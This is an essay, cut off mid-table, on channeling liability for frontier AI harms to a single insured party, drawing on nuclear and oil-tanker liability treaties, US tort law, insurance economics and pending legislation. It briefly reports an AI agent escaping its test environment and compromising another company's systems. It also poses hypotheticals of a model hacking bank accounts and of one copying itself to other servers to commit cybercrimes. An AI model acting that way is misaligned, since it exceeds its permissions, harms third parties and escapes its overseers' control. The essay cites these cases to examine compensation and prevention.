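# Channeling liability for frontier AI harms to a single insured party

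## What it means to channel liability

Channeling liability means directing all legal claims for a kind of harm to one party that the law names in advance. Treaties channel claims for tanker oil spills to the shipowner and claims for nuclear accidents to the plant operator. The named party usually must carry insurance, and its liability for one accident is often capped. Legal scholars have recently considered the same approach for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products that run on them.

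*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who gives an AI model a harmless goal, such as making money, which the model pursues by hacking into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this. Suppose that three businesses were involved. A frontier developer trained the model, a deployer built it into a bookkeeping assistant and sold subscriptions, and a small shop, the operator, was running the assistant when the theft happened. The victim has no contract with any of them. The developer can blame the deployer for giving the assistant access to the open internet, the deployer can blame the model, and the shop can say that it only typed an instruction. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) adds that all three could blame the machine by arguing that it acted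 autonomously.

Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* reports that during security testing, an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment, reached the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, which makes it easier to decide whom to sue than it will often be.

### The parts of a channeling regime

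The first part is the **named party**. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, a mostly European treaty on nuclear liability, a public authority designates the operator of each plant, normally the licence holder, and the courts must accept that choice. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the treaty's official commentary, explains that several people could be responsible for an accident and victims would have great difficulty establishing which of them was. "Operator" in nuclear law therefore means the designated party, whether or not it owns the plant, while in AI it means whoever runs the system when the harm occurs, which may be a very small business.

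Even when liability is channeled to a single party, victims must still prove causation. Claimants under the Paris Convention, for example, must show that the nuclear incident caused their damage. For AI harms, proving causation could be harder than identifying the defendant. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system.

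**Strict liability** is liability without proof of carelessness. In most accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but courts have long applied strict liability to a few activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Nuclear law adopted it because the technology is so complex that victims would struggle to prove negligence. The same reasoning easily extends to an AI model whose developer did not predict what it would do.

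The next element is **exclusivity**, which takes two forms. Under *legal channeling*, victims can sue only the named party, and its suppliers and contractors are immune. Under *economic channeling*, victims can still sue the others, but the named party's insurance covers their liability. Abraham, in *Nuclear Liability*, traces both forms to the American nuclear industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US nuclear liability law, uses the economic form. Two years later, a report from Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum argued for the legal form, on the ground that a supplier loses control of a component after delivery. That argument applies poorly to an AI developer that serves its model from its own data centres, because it is doubtful that such a developer ever "delivers" anything in this sense.

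The Nuclear Energy Agency gives two other reasons for exclusivity, and these apply more readily outside the nuclear industry. Exclusivity avoids a long series of suits and countersuits. It also conserves insurers' limited capacity, because if every supplier could face the same claim, each would need its own cover for the same accident.

That second ground also explains the limits on **recourse**, the right of a party that has paid compensation to recover it from someone else who was at fault. If a nuclear operator could pay the victims and then sue the pump maker, the pump maker would still need insurance. The Paris Convention therefore allows recourse only against an individual who meant to cause the damage, or where a contract expressly provides for it, so even a careless supplier may pay nothing.

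A **liability cap** is the most that the liable party can be made to pay for one event. It is generally part of a bargain. According to Abraham, operators under Price-Anderson accepted strict liability in return for capped damages and guaranteed cover at manageable premiums. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* gives the industry's argument that because society wanted nuclear power, it had to carry the risk above a certain level. In practice, losses above the cap fall on taxpayers or victims.

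**Compulsory cover** is insurance or other financial security that the law requires before anyone may carry on the activity. **Direct action** is the victim's right to claim from the insurer itself, which matters most when the named party is bankrupt, abroad or unresponsive. The Paris Convention leaves direct action to national law. A regime may also add a **fund or state guarantee** to cover losses beyond the named party's cover. According to EU Monitor, nuclear law in much of Europe has three tiers: the operator's insurance pays first, then the state where the plant stands, then all the member states together.

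Lawmakers have adopted these parts separately. Some Paris Convention countries put no cap on the operator's liability but require only a limited amount of insurance. Austria went further in 1998, imposing unlimited strict liability and giving suppliers no immunity. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Domestic Approaches*, a supplier sued under the Austrian law can have the claim dismissed by proving that the operator is able to pay, but the courts may reopen the case if the operator then fails to pay. An argument for requiring AI developers to carry insurance therefore doesn't by itself justify capping their liability or giving anyone else immunity.

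### Firms that cannot pay

Even when the law has named a party and made it strictly liable, that party may be unable to pay the full damages a court could award. Such a party is called judgment-proof, and this is the standard reason for requiring insurance (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they can only lose $30,000.

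Suppose a firm has $5bn in assets and its AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100bn of harm to strangers. A safety measure costing $200m a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. Society should want the firm to adopt it, because it would avoid $500m a year in expected harm. But the firm can lose only its $5bn, so the firm declines, because the measure would reduce its own expected loss by $25m a year.

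*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives a general model in which spending *x* on care leaves a probability *p(x)* of harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A firm with assets *y* instead minimises *x + p(x)·min(y, h)*, because it can lose no more than *y*. The further *y* falls below *h*, the less care the firm takes.

The firm's decision about whether to run the system is distorted in the same way. Even with the measure in place, running the system costs society $700m a year ($200m for care and $500m in expected harm), so it is worth running only if it brings in more than that. Without the measure, the firm expects to lose $50m a year to liability, so it will run the system if it brings in more than $50m.

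The firm will not buy insurance voluntarily either. At a fair premium, one equal to the expected payout, $60bn of cover would cost $600m a year, and a $100bn accident would still ruin the firm. Almost all of the premium would protect other people from losses the firm would never have paid for, which is the case for making insurance compulsory.

Suppose the law requires cover, and the insurer can see whether the firm has adopted the measure and prices accordingly:

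| Cover required | Yearly premium without the measure | Yearly premium with it | Saving | Worth $200m to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $20m | $10m | $10m | No |
| $20bn | $200m | $100m | $100m | No |
| $60bn | $600m | $300m | $300m | Yes |
| $100bn | $1,000m | $500m | $500m | Yes |

The firm's own remaining assets add at most $25m to the saving, which doesn't change any of the answers. The measure becomes worth its cost once insurance cover and remaining assets together reach $40bn.

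Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that no company has assembled more than $20bn of liability cover, and treats this as roughly the limit of what commercial insurers can offer. With that much cover, the firm in the example would still not buy the precaution. So even a mandate that looks large can leave the most expensive precautions unbought. The example does not show that $20bn of cover is useless, because the firm would buy a cheaper precaution, and a real developer has many to choose from at many prices.

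A low cap can be worse than no regime. If the law caps the firm's liability at $2bn and requires $2bn of cover, the firm loses none of its own assets in a $100bn accident, and the measure is worth $10m a year to it instead of $25m.

Shavell showed that when a firm's assets are too small to cover the harm it might cause, negligence gives it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes a payout less likely. This is a serious objection to strict liability for such firms, and one reason Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence for frontier developers. In the example, if courts treat the $200m measure as the required standard of care, an uninsured firm adopts it under negligence once its assets reach $20bn, but under strict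 liability only once they reach $40bn. However, negligence works this way only if courts can identify the right measure, and it leaves victims with nothing when a careful firm causes a disaster. Compulsory insurance can also restore the incentive, while keeping strict liability in place.

The case for requiring insurance is strongest when the victims are strangers to the firm. Customers who know about a risk can pay less for the product or go elsewhere, and Shavell finds that insurance requirements tend to do harm where a firm endangers only its own customers. A stranger whose bank account an AI agent empties has no such choice. Trout likewise expects insurers to do the most good in rare, very large accidents that hit outsiders, and gives the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

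### What the insurer can see

Everything in the table depends on the insurer knowing whether the firm has adopted the measure. If the insurer can't tell, the premium on $60bn of cover is $600m either way. After paying it, the firm has $4.4bn left to lose, so the measure is worth $22m a year to it, slightly less than the $25m it was worth without insurance.

This is a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the cost of a loss. The familiar kind affects people who could have paid for the loss themselves. For example, a driver with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 liability has much less reason to be careful once an insurer covers $80,000 of it. The firm in the example shows a second kind, which Shavell calls premium-related, where paying the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. With either kind, when insurers cannot observe how careful firms are, compulsory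 cover can work less well than a rule that only firms with a minimum level of assets may take part.

Some precautions are easier for an insurer to observe than others. Shavell contrasts a safety device, which an inspector can check easily, with the quality of a nuclear plant's staff training, which is much harder to judge. An AI developer's access controls seem similarly easy to check, but how seriously its staff treat a worrying test result seems harder to judge, and a good deal of AI safety work is of that second kind.

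Insurers can try to reduce moral hazard in several ways, which Trout collects from the older literature. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the matter. Insurers can base each firm's premium on its own risk, inspect the firm, and use a deductible to leave it with the first part of any loss. They can also refuse cover or require certain practices as a condition of it. Some insurers coach their clients or enforce private safety codes, and some pay for safety research or lobby the government for stricter rules.

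Some of these tools are poorly suited to catastrophes. A firm can't pay a deductible larger than its assets, so for a $5bn company facing a $100bn accident, a deductible adds nothing to the existing threat of ruin. Insurers can also refuse to pay when a policyholder has broken the policy's terms. This gives policyholders a reason to comply, but it means victims don't get paid by the insurer unless the law bars insurers from using that defence against them. Insurers also don't always try hard to reduce risk. Trout records cases raised by sceptics in which insurers underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Theory alone can't settle which behaviour prevails, so we need to look at the record of actual regimes.

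### Two tests

The first test of any of these regimes is whether it led the people who could prevent accidents to take precautions they would not otherwise have taken. A fall in accidents is evidence of this but not proof, since regulation or better technology may have caused it. The second test is whether victims were paid in full and on time.

A regime can pass one test and fail the other. A state fund that settles every claim promptly out of general taxation compensates victims well but gives the industry no reason to be careful. An insurer that inspects well but sells only $2bn of cover may prevent many accidents and still cover only 2% of the losses from a $100bn one. "In full" has to mean the victims' actual losses, because a fund that pays out up to its cap has met its legal duty even if their losses are greater. Radiation injuries may appear only years after an accident, and the Paris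 Convention also limits how long the operator stays liable, so a regime could pay every valid claim it receives and still miss people who fell ill too late to file one.

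## Who pays for frontier AI harm in the United States today

The United States has no channeling rule for AI. A third party injured by an AI system has to decide whom to sue, bring claims mostly under state tort law, and prove a case against each defendant. No general rule requires frontier developers or their customers to carry insurance for such claims, so a defendant who loses may be unable to pay the victim.

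### What the stranger has to prove

To win in negligence, the victim of the bookkeeping assistant's theft has to show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the loss through that failure. The loss must also be a foreseeable enough result of the failure, which lawyers call proximate cause. The claim against the shop looks nearly hopeless because the shop only typed an ordinary instruction. To sue the developer, the victim needs evidence about training and testing that the developer holds, and probably an expert to explain what a more careful lab would have done. Few precedents settle how careful AI companies have to be, or who pays when an agent goes rogue, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

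Under product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective when it left the maker and that the defect caused the harm. Courts accept these claims from bystanders who have no contract with the maker. In principle, the maker is liable even if it took reasonable care. But when the complaint is about design, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. In the case of the bookkeeping assistant, the victim could easily propose having a human approve each payment, but would find it much harder to prove that different training would have stopped the model from hacking a bank.

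Many courts also refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as those from a bank theft, in negligence or product liability when the victim has suffered no injury or property damage. The rule has exceptions and varies by state, but it could defeat the victim's claim before a court considers what the developer did wrong.

Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot or agent is a "product". *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) describes two early cases. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide after months of chatbot conversations argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. The company replied that its output was protected speech. The judge was not persuaded and let the suit go forward, without finding that the chatbot was defective.

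*Walters v. OpenAI* is closer to a stranger's claim. ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme, and the host sued for defamation. OpenAI won by arguing that nobody could reasonably have taken the output as fact. It did not invoke Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Tran suggests that invoking it would have risked a ruling that AI output isn't speech, which would also have deprived OpenAI of its free-speech defence.

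### When several companies share the fault

Suppose the theft costs the victim $10m, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the deployer, 30% to the developer and 20% to the shop. Some states apply "joint and several" liability, which lets the victim collect the whole $10m from any one defendant, who must then try to recover from the others. In other states, each defendant owes only its own share. If the deployer is bankrupt with no assets and the shop has $200,000, the victim collects $10m under the first rule and $3.2m under the second. Many states mix the two rules, for example by holding a defendant liable for the full amount only if its share of the fault is above a certain level.

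Joint and several liability achieves part of what channeling would, because a victim can collect full damages from one solvent defendant. But the victim still has to prove that defendant was at fault.

Deliberate misuse makes it harder to hold the developer liable. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the developer can argue that the crime, not the model, was the legal cause of the harm. In some states the jury can also assign part of the fault to the criminal, even if nobody finds them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, whom Eastland quotes, considers it unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

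### What Washington has proposed

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, whose recommendations to Congress include stopping states from penalising a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. The framework is nonbinding and also includes a caution against open-ended liability in general, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026). The law firm Proskauer (2026) interprets the recommendation on developer penalties as something like a liability shield, but not full immunity, because states would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting consumers and children.

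This is almost the reverse of channeling. It would shield the developer from liability for some harms without assigning that liability to anyone else or requiring anyone to be insured. Someone who lost their savings to a scammer using a chatbot might have a claim only against the scammer.

The shield would not obviously cover the bookkeeping case, where the shop gave a lawful instruction and the model broke the law. Tran calls the cases in between a grey area, because a model's output depends on both the developer's design and the user's input. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols. Tran expects that kind of rule to survive, because a company without a protocol has broken the law whatever its users did. A broader duty, such as adapting safeguards as users change their behaviour, would make it easier for a developer to argue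 that the state was punishing it for its users' conduct.

The administration asked Congress to turn the framework into law by the end of 2026. Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a 291-page discussion draft of a national AI bill. The draft mostly follows the White House's priorities, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that it departs from them on developers' liability and would repeal Section 230. Neither the framework nor the draft is law. Proskauer doubted that Congress would pass the framework's sweeping limits on state law, noting that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

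By October, senior figures were speaking more favorably about liability. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, support holding developers financially responsible under existing law and argue that this would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm," but didn't specify what would happen if they failed to.

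These positions are hard to reconcile because existing liability law is largely state law, and the March framework asks Congress to restrict what states can do with it. They could be consistent if the framework protects developers from liability for their users' crimes, while Bessent and Sacks are thinking of models that misbehave on their own. But there would still be a dispute whenever an agent goes wrong partly because of its instructions. Legal experts also told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the federal government to use in this way.

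The *AI LEAD Act* comes closest to channeling of any federal bill. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, where PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in June 2026.

The bill would create a federal right to sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer took "all possible care" and had no contract with the claimant. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that much of this resembles ordinary product liability. The bill would still let states give victims stronger protection.

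A few of the bill's provisions would especially help strangers. "Harm" includes financial injury, so the victim of a bank theft could sue. "Design" includes unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system, so a developer would find it hard to argue that an ability it never planned was not part of the design. For design claims, a court could also infer that a defect caused the harm, even if the victim could not identify a specific flaw, as long as the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not due solely to other causes.

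A deployer, meaning a business that licenses an AI system, would not be liable merely for owning or using it, but would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A court could also hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise out of reach. If a solvent developer is before the court, a deployer that is not liable for its own conduct could have the claim against it dismissed. Austria's nuclear law lets suppliers avoid claims in a similar way.

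The bill's broad definition of a deployer is a problem. It covers anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for their own business, so it includes both a small shop and the company that sold the shop its AI assistant. If a developer caused $100bn of harm and went bankrupt, a court could hold the shop liable in its place. The shop could then seek indemnification, but from a bankrupt developer. The bill doesn't require insurance, so the victim would have a second defendant that might also be unable to pay. The rule might work better for large deployers, which would have a reason to check a developer's finances and insurance before building on its model.

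### The insurance that exists

A deployer or operator facing a claim would first turn to its ordinary business liability policy. Insurers wrote most of these policies before generative AI was in wide use, and the policies generally cover AI because they don't exclude it. That is starting to change. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS.

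More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The Insurance Services Office publishes standard wording for US insurers, and its generative AI exclusion for general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could remove coverage. AIG has permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so.

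How much this matters to a stranger depends on the kind of harm. A table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, coverage is excluded in 90, limited in 9 and available in 13. These counts overstate the gap, because a risk needs only one policy to cover it and some policies aren't meant to cover some risks, such as employment insurance for a data breach. Businesses can still insure against bodily injury and physical damage, at least for now, so someone injured by an AI-controlled machine is in a better position than someone who loses only money.

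Specialist insurers such as CFC and Armilla sell policies that expressly cover AI, but CSIS reports that these cover at most $25m to $50m per customer. That is plenty for many AI accidents, such as Air Canada's liability of 812 Canadian dollars for what its chatbot told a customer, but very little for a deployer whose agent has broken into a bank.

Insurers are cautious for two main reasons. First, they often cannot see which models a client runs or whether the client's controls work, as the previous section described. Second, insurance depends on losses being mostly independent, but one defect in a popular model could hit every business using it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism and nuclear accidents, and proposes a federal backstop.

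Developers' own cover is larger but still small next to the claims they might face. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300m of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times that the true amount was much lower (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, October 2025). In the earlier example of the $200m safety measure, adopting the measure would cut the premium on a fairly priced $300m policy by only $1.5m a year, so cover on this scale gives a developer almost no reason to buy expensive precautions.

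According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have explored having their own insurance subsidiaries, known as captives. A pure captive can set money aside for claims, but unless it buys reinsurance, all of that money comes from the parent company.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In its share prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic tells investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026; reported in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). In the company's view, a single insurer or even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks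 to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

Anthropic warns investors not to count on insurance to pay for a catastrophe, but companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so we can't infer from the warning how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5bn that the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright suit by authors, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Semafor had reported in 2025 that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. A copyright settlement differs from an accident, but it shows that a rich developer can pay claims that exceed its insurance.

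Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic had about $131bn on hand before it sold any shares to the public. In the earlier example, the safety measure became worth buying once a firm had $40bn, so a firm with $131bn would buy it without any insurance. The standard argument for compulsory insurance is therefore weaker for the richest developers than the example suggested. It still applies to smaller developers, to most deployers, and to any accident that causes more harm than the developer's assets could cover.

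The $131bn isn't set aside for victims, either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn. If a developer with commitments like these went bankrupt after an accident, its victims would normally share what was left with its other unsecured creditors. An insurance policy that victims could claim from directly would avoid this problem, up to the policy's limit.

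Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh other interests alongside its shareholders' profits. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic includes among these "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct." The company is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives an injured stranger no right to enforce this duty, even one who seems to fit that description. The stranger would have to sue in tort.

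### What contracts can and cannot move

Developers and deployers also divide losses between themselves by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. CSIS reports that Anthropic and other model providers offer comparable terms. The main exception is for intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover customers' losses (an indemnity) from claims that the model infringed someone's rights. These indemnities don't cover bodily injury, fraud or cyberattacks.

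Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus indemnities with no upper limit. Such an indemnity can shift a large loss back to the developer, but only if it covers the type of claim brought.

Suppose a deployer with $10m in assets and no insurance pays a developer $2m a year for access to a model. The deployer's agent then causes $50m of damage to a stranger's factory. What the stranger can collect depends on whom the court holds liable and, if that is the deployer, on the contract:

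| Liable to the stranger | Contract between developer and deployer | Most the stranger can collect | Most the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | Developer's liability capped at a year's fees | $12m | $2m |
| Deployer only | Uncapped indemnity that covers this claim | $50m | $50m |
| Developer only | Developer's liability capped at a year's fees | $50m | $50m |

In the last row the cap makes no difference, because a contract binds only its parties and the stranger isn't one of them. An arbitration clause wouldn't bind the stranger either, for the same reason. In the first row the cap doesn't bind the stranger, but it still costs them $38m, because it limits what the deployer can recover from the developer and the deployer has little money of its own. If the deployer has other creditors, the stranger would probably recover less than the $12m.

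CSIS reports that even large deployers routinely accept such terms because only a few companies provide frontier models. It defends the developers on the grounds that they cannot yet price their own risks, so they should not be expected to take on their customers' risks as well. That may explain why the caps exist, but the caps leave much of the risk with smaller companies that are even less able to judge it.

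The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would also stop a developer from enforcing a contract term that "unreasonably limits liability" for harm caused by its system. The bill doesn't define "unreasonably," so courts would have to decide whether a cap of one year's fees is unreasonable.

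## Oil tankers: the conventions that make the shipowner liable

On March 18, 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on a reef off Cornwall with 119,000 tonnes of crude oil aboard. The whole cargo leaked out over the next twelve days, and oil reached south-west England, the Channel Islands and Brittany. Barracuda Tanker Corporation owned the ship, Union Oil of California leased it, and BP had chartered it to bring the oil to Wales.

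Britain spent more than £3m responding to the 1967 Torrey Canyon oil spill, which included bombing the wreck, and France spent 38.3m francs. *Liability and Compensation for Ship-source Oil Pollution in the Marine Environment* (2021), by the International Group of P&I Clubs, IOPC Funds and ITOPF, describes their attempts to recover the money. Britain sued the owners of the ship and the cargo, who replied that Britain had caused the pollution itself by bombing the ship without permission. Britain had to prove negligence or that the ship was unseaworthy, and could not. A US court awarded only $50, because American law let a shipowner limit its liability to the value of whatever survived the accident, and only one lifeboat had.

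The two governments did better by seizing sister ships, Britain in Singapore and France in Rotterdam. Each settled for about £1.5m, years after the spill. This worked only because the owner had other ships, since a company with a single tanker would have had nothing left to seize.

The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, took the problem to the UN's shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In May 1967 the agency drew up 21 proposals for study. One would make insurance compulsory for all vessels, and another would make shipowners pay for the damage their ships caused "without consideration of negligence".

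### Ship or cargo?

Governments met in Brussels in November 1969 to write a treaty, and disagreed about whether shipowners or cargo owners should pay for oil damage. Some favored making shipowners liable because they hire the crew, maintain the hull and control the voyage. Others wanted cargo owners to pay because the oil causes the damage and oil companies had far more money than most shipowners. Shipowners also objected to strict liability without a limit, which they doubted they could insure.

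According to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*, the agreement to hold shipowners strictly liable depended on two conditions: a fixed limit on what the owner would pay, and an international fund through which cargo interests would pay the rest. The 1969 Civil Liability Convention covers the owner's share, and the 1971 Fund Convention set up the fund, which opened in October 1978.

In the late 1960s, before either treaty took effect, seven oil companies that ran tankers set up a voluntary scheme, TOVALOP, whose members accepted strict liability up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage. Cargo owners added a second scheme, CRISTAL, to pay above that limit. People now take strict liability for pollution for granted, but it was an innovation when TOVALOP introduced it, as Marchand (2017) notes in *The International Law Regarding Ship-Source Pollution Liability and Compensation*.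 Both schemes closed in 1997, once enough countries had joined the treaties.

The treaty makes the *registered* owner liable, which had practical advantages over the alternatives. A victim can look the owner up in a public register. The cargo's owner is harder to identify, because one tanker may carry oil for several companies and a cargo can be sold at sea. Governments can also inspect a ship, detain it in port or refuse to register it. Most shipowners already bought liability insurance through P&I clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners.

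The registered owner is often a company with one ship and few other assets, and after a bad spill that ship may have sunk. Making the owner liable would therefore have achieved little without compulsory insurance.

The Brussels delegates had to choose between the party in control and the party with money, and they ended up making both pay, in layers. The choice may be easier for frontier AI, because the largest developers have both money and considerable control over how their models behave. It would be much more like the tanker problem if a small deployer ran a model on its own servers.

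### What the owner owes

The versions now in force date from 1992, and IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) prints them in full. (The IOPC Funds are the intergovernmental bodies that pay claims above the owner's limit.) Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the owner of a tanker is strictly liable for pollution damage from its oil. The owner can escape only by proving one of the following:

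- the damage resulted from war or from an exceptional and irresistible natural event;
- someone else wholly caused it, on purpose;
- a government wholly caused it by neglecting lights or other navigational aids.

The owner may also owe less, or nothing, to a victim who was partly or wholly to blame for their own loss.

These defenses are narrow. In 2007 a crane barge broke loose from its tow in bad weather and hit the *Hebei Spirit*, a tanker anchored off South Korea. The tanker's owner was still liable, because nobody on the barge had meant to cause a spill. The second defense would matter much more if lawmakers copied it into an AI statute, because deliberate misuse is one of the main ways an AI model could cause harm, whereas few people sink tankers deliberately. In each misuse case, the developer would argue that the person who misused the model had wholly caused the harm.

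The convention bars claims against the owner's employees and agents, the crew, the pilot, anyone else who performs services for the ship, the ship's charterer, manager and operator, salvors, and people taking measures to prevent pollution. Victims can sue one of them only if that person caused the damage intentionally, or "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result".

The list omits some obvious defendants: shipbuilders, the other vessel in a collision, a cargo owner that has not chartered the ship, and the owner's parent company. IOPC Funds (2025) confirms that victims may still bring claims outside the convention against anyone other than the owner who is not on the list. So the convention uses legal channeling for only some parties, while nuclear treaties protect every supplier.

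The owner also has more freedom to seek recourse than under nuclear law, and can seek it from anyone, including people on the list. In the *Hebei Spirit* case, the tanker's P&I club and the international fund sued the owner and the operator of the barge and its tug, and recovered a small part of what they had paid. Allowing recourse gives pilots, charterers and the operators of other vessels some reason to be careful, but it means they still need their own insurance.

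**The cap** depends on the ship's size. It is 4.51m Special Drawing Rights (SDR) for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 SDR for each further ton, up to a maximum of 89.77m SDR. Gross tons measure a ship's volume. The SDR is an International Monetary Fund accounting unit whose value follows a basket of major currencies. One SDR was worth about $1.33 in the IOPC Funds' 2025 paper.

To use the cap, the owner deposits the full amount with a court or provides a guarantee for it. Claimants then share that sum in proportion to their losses and cannot claim the owner's other assets. The owner loses the cap only if the damage resulted from its *personal* act or omission, committed intentionally or with the same kind of recklessness that removes immunity from people on the list. A captain's recklessness does not remove the owner's cap. Under the 1969 text, the owner lost the cap if it was at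 fault, so in 1992 shipowners accepted higher limits in exchange for limits that are much harder to break.

**Compulsory cover** applies to any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk. The owner must insure its liability up to the cap, and the ship must carry a government-issued certificate of that insurance. Countries in the treaty may not let their own tankers trade without a certificate. They must also require insurance from every such tanker that enters their ports, including those registered outside the treaty countries, so an owner who registers a ship elsewhere to avoid insuring it loses access to a large share of the world's ports. The insurer must normally give the authorities at least three months' notice before canceling the policy.

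The convention also allows **direct action**, which means that victims can sue the insurer directly. The insurer can rely on the cap even if the owner has lost the right to it, and can use any of the owner's defenses except bankruptcy. It can also refuse to pay if the owner deliberately caused the damage. But it can't use other defenses that it would have had against the owner, such as an unpaid premium or a breach of the policy's terms.

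Victims must sue within three years of the damage and within six years of the accident. They sue in the courts of a country where the damage happened, and other member countries must enforce the judgment.

The treaty covers some purely financial losses that American courts would often refuse to compensate. After the *Braer* ran aground in Shetland in 1993, the owner's insurer and the fund paid out £51.9m, of which £38.5m went on fishery losses, much of it for salmon that farms could not sell. But apart from lost profits, the treaty covers environmental damage only up to the cost of reasonable restoration work that someone has done or will do, so the owner owes nothing under it for damage that nobody can repair.

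### The two funds above the cap

The 1992 Fund pays when claims exceed the owner's cap, when the owner can't pay, when nobody can identify the ship, or when one of the owner's defenses other than war succeeds. It therefore covers sabotage, for which the owner owes nothing. The claimant must still show that the oil came from a tanker. The owner and the Fund together pay at most 203m SDR per spill.

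A third layer, the Supplementary Fund, opened in 2005 and raises the total to 750m SDR. Countries can choose whether to join it. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 123 members of the 1992 Fund but only 34 of the Supplementary Fund.

Companies pay into both funds if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. The money for large claims comes mostly from levies after each accident. In November 2025, for example, the 1992 Fund's members decided to raise £15m for a 2024 spill in Singapore and £5m for a 2023 spill in the Philippines. Such a levy is much like a retrospective premium, a charge on every firm in an industry after one firm's accident. Importers in India receive about 17% of the oil that counts towards contributions, and those in Japan and South Korea about 10% each.

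Suppose that a tanker of 50,000 gross tons spills its cargo and causes 406m SDR (about $540m) of valid claims. The owner's cap is 4.51m + 45,000 × 631, or about 32.9m SDR. The rest depends on which funds the country has joined:

| Who bears the loss | Country in the 1992 Fund only | Country also in the Supplementary Fund |
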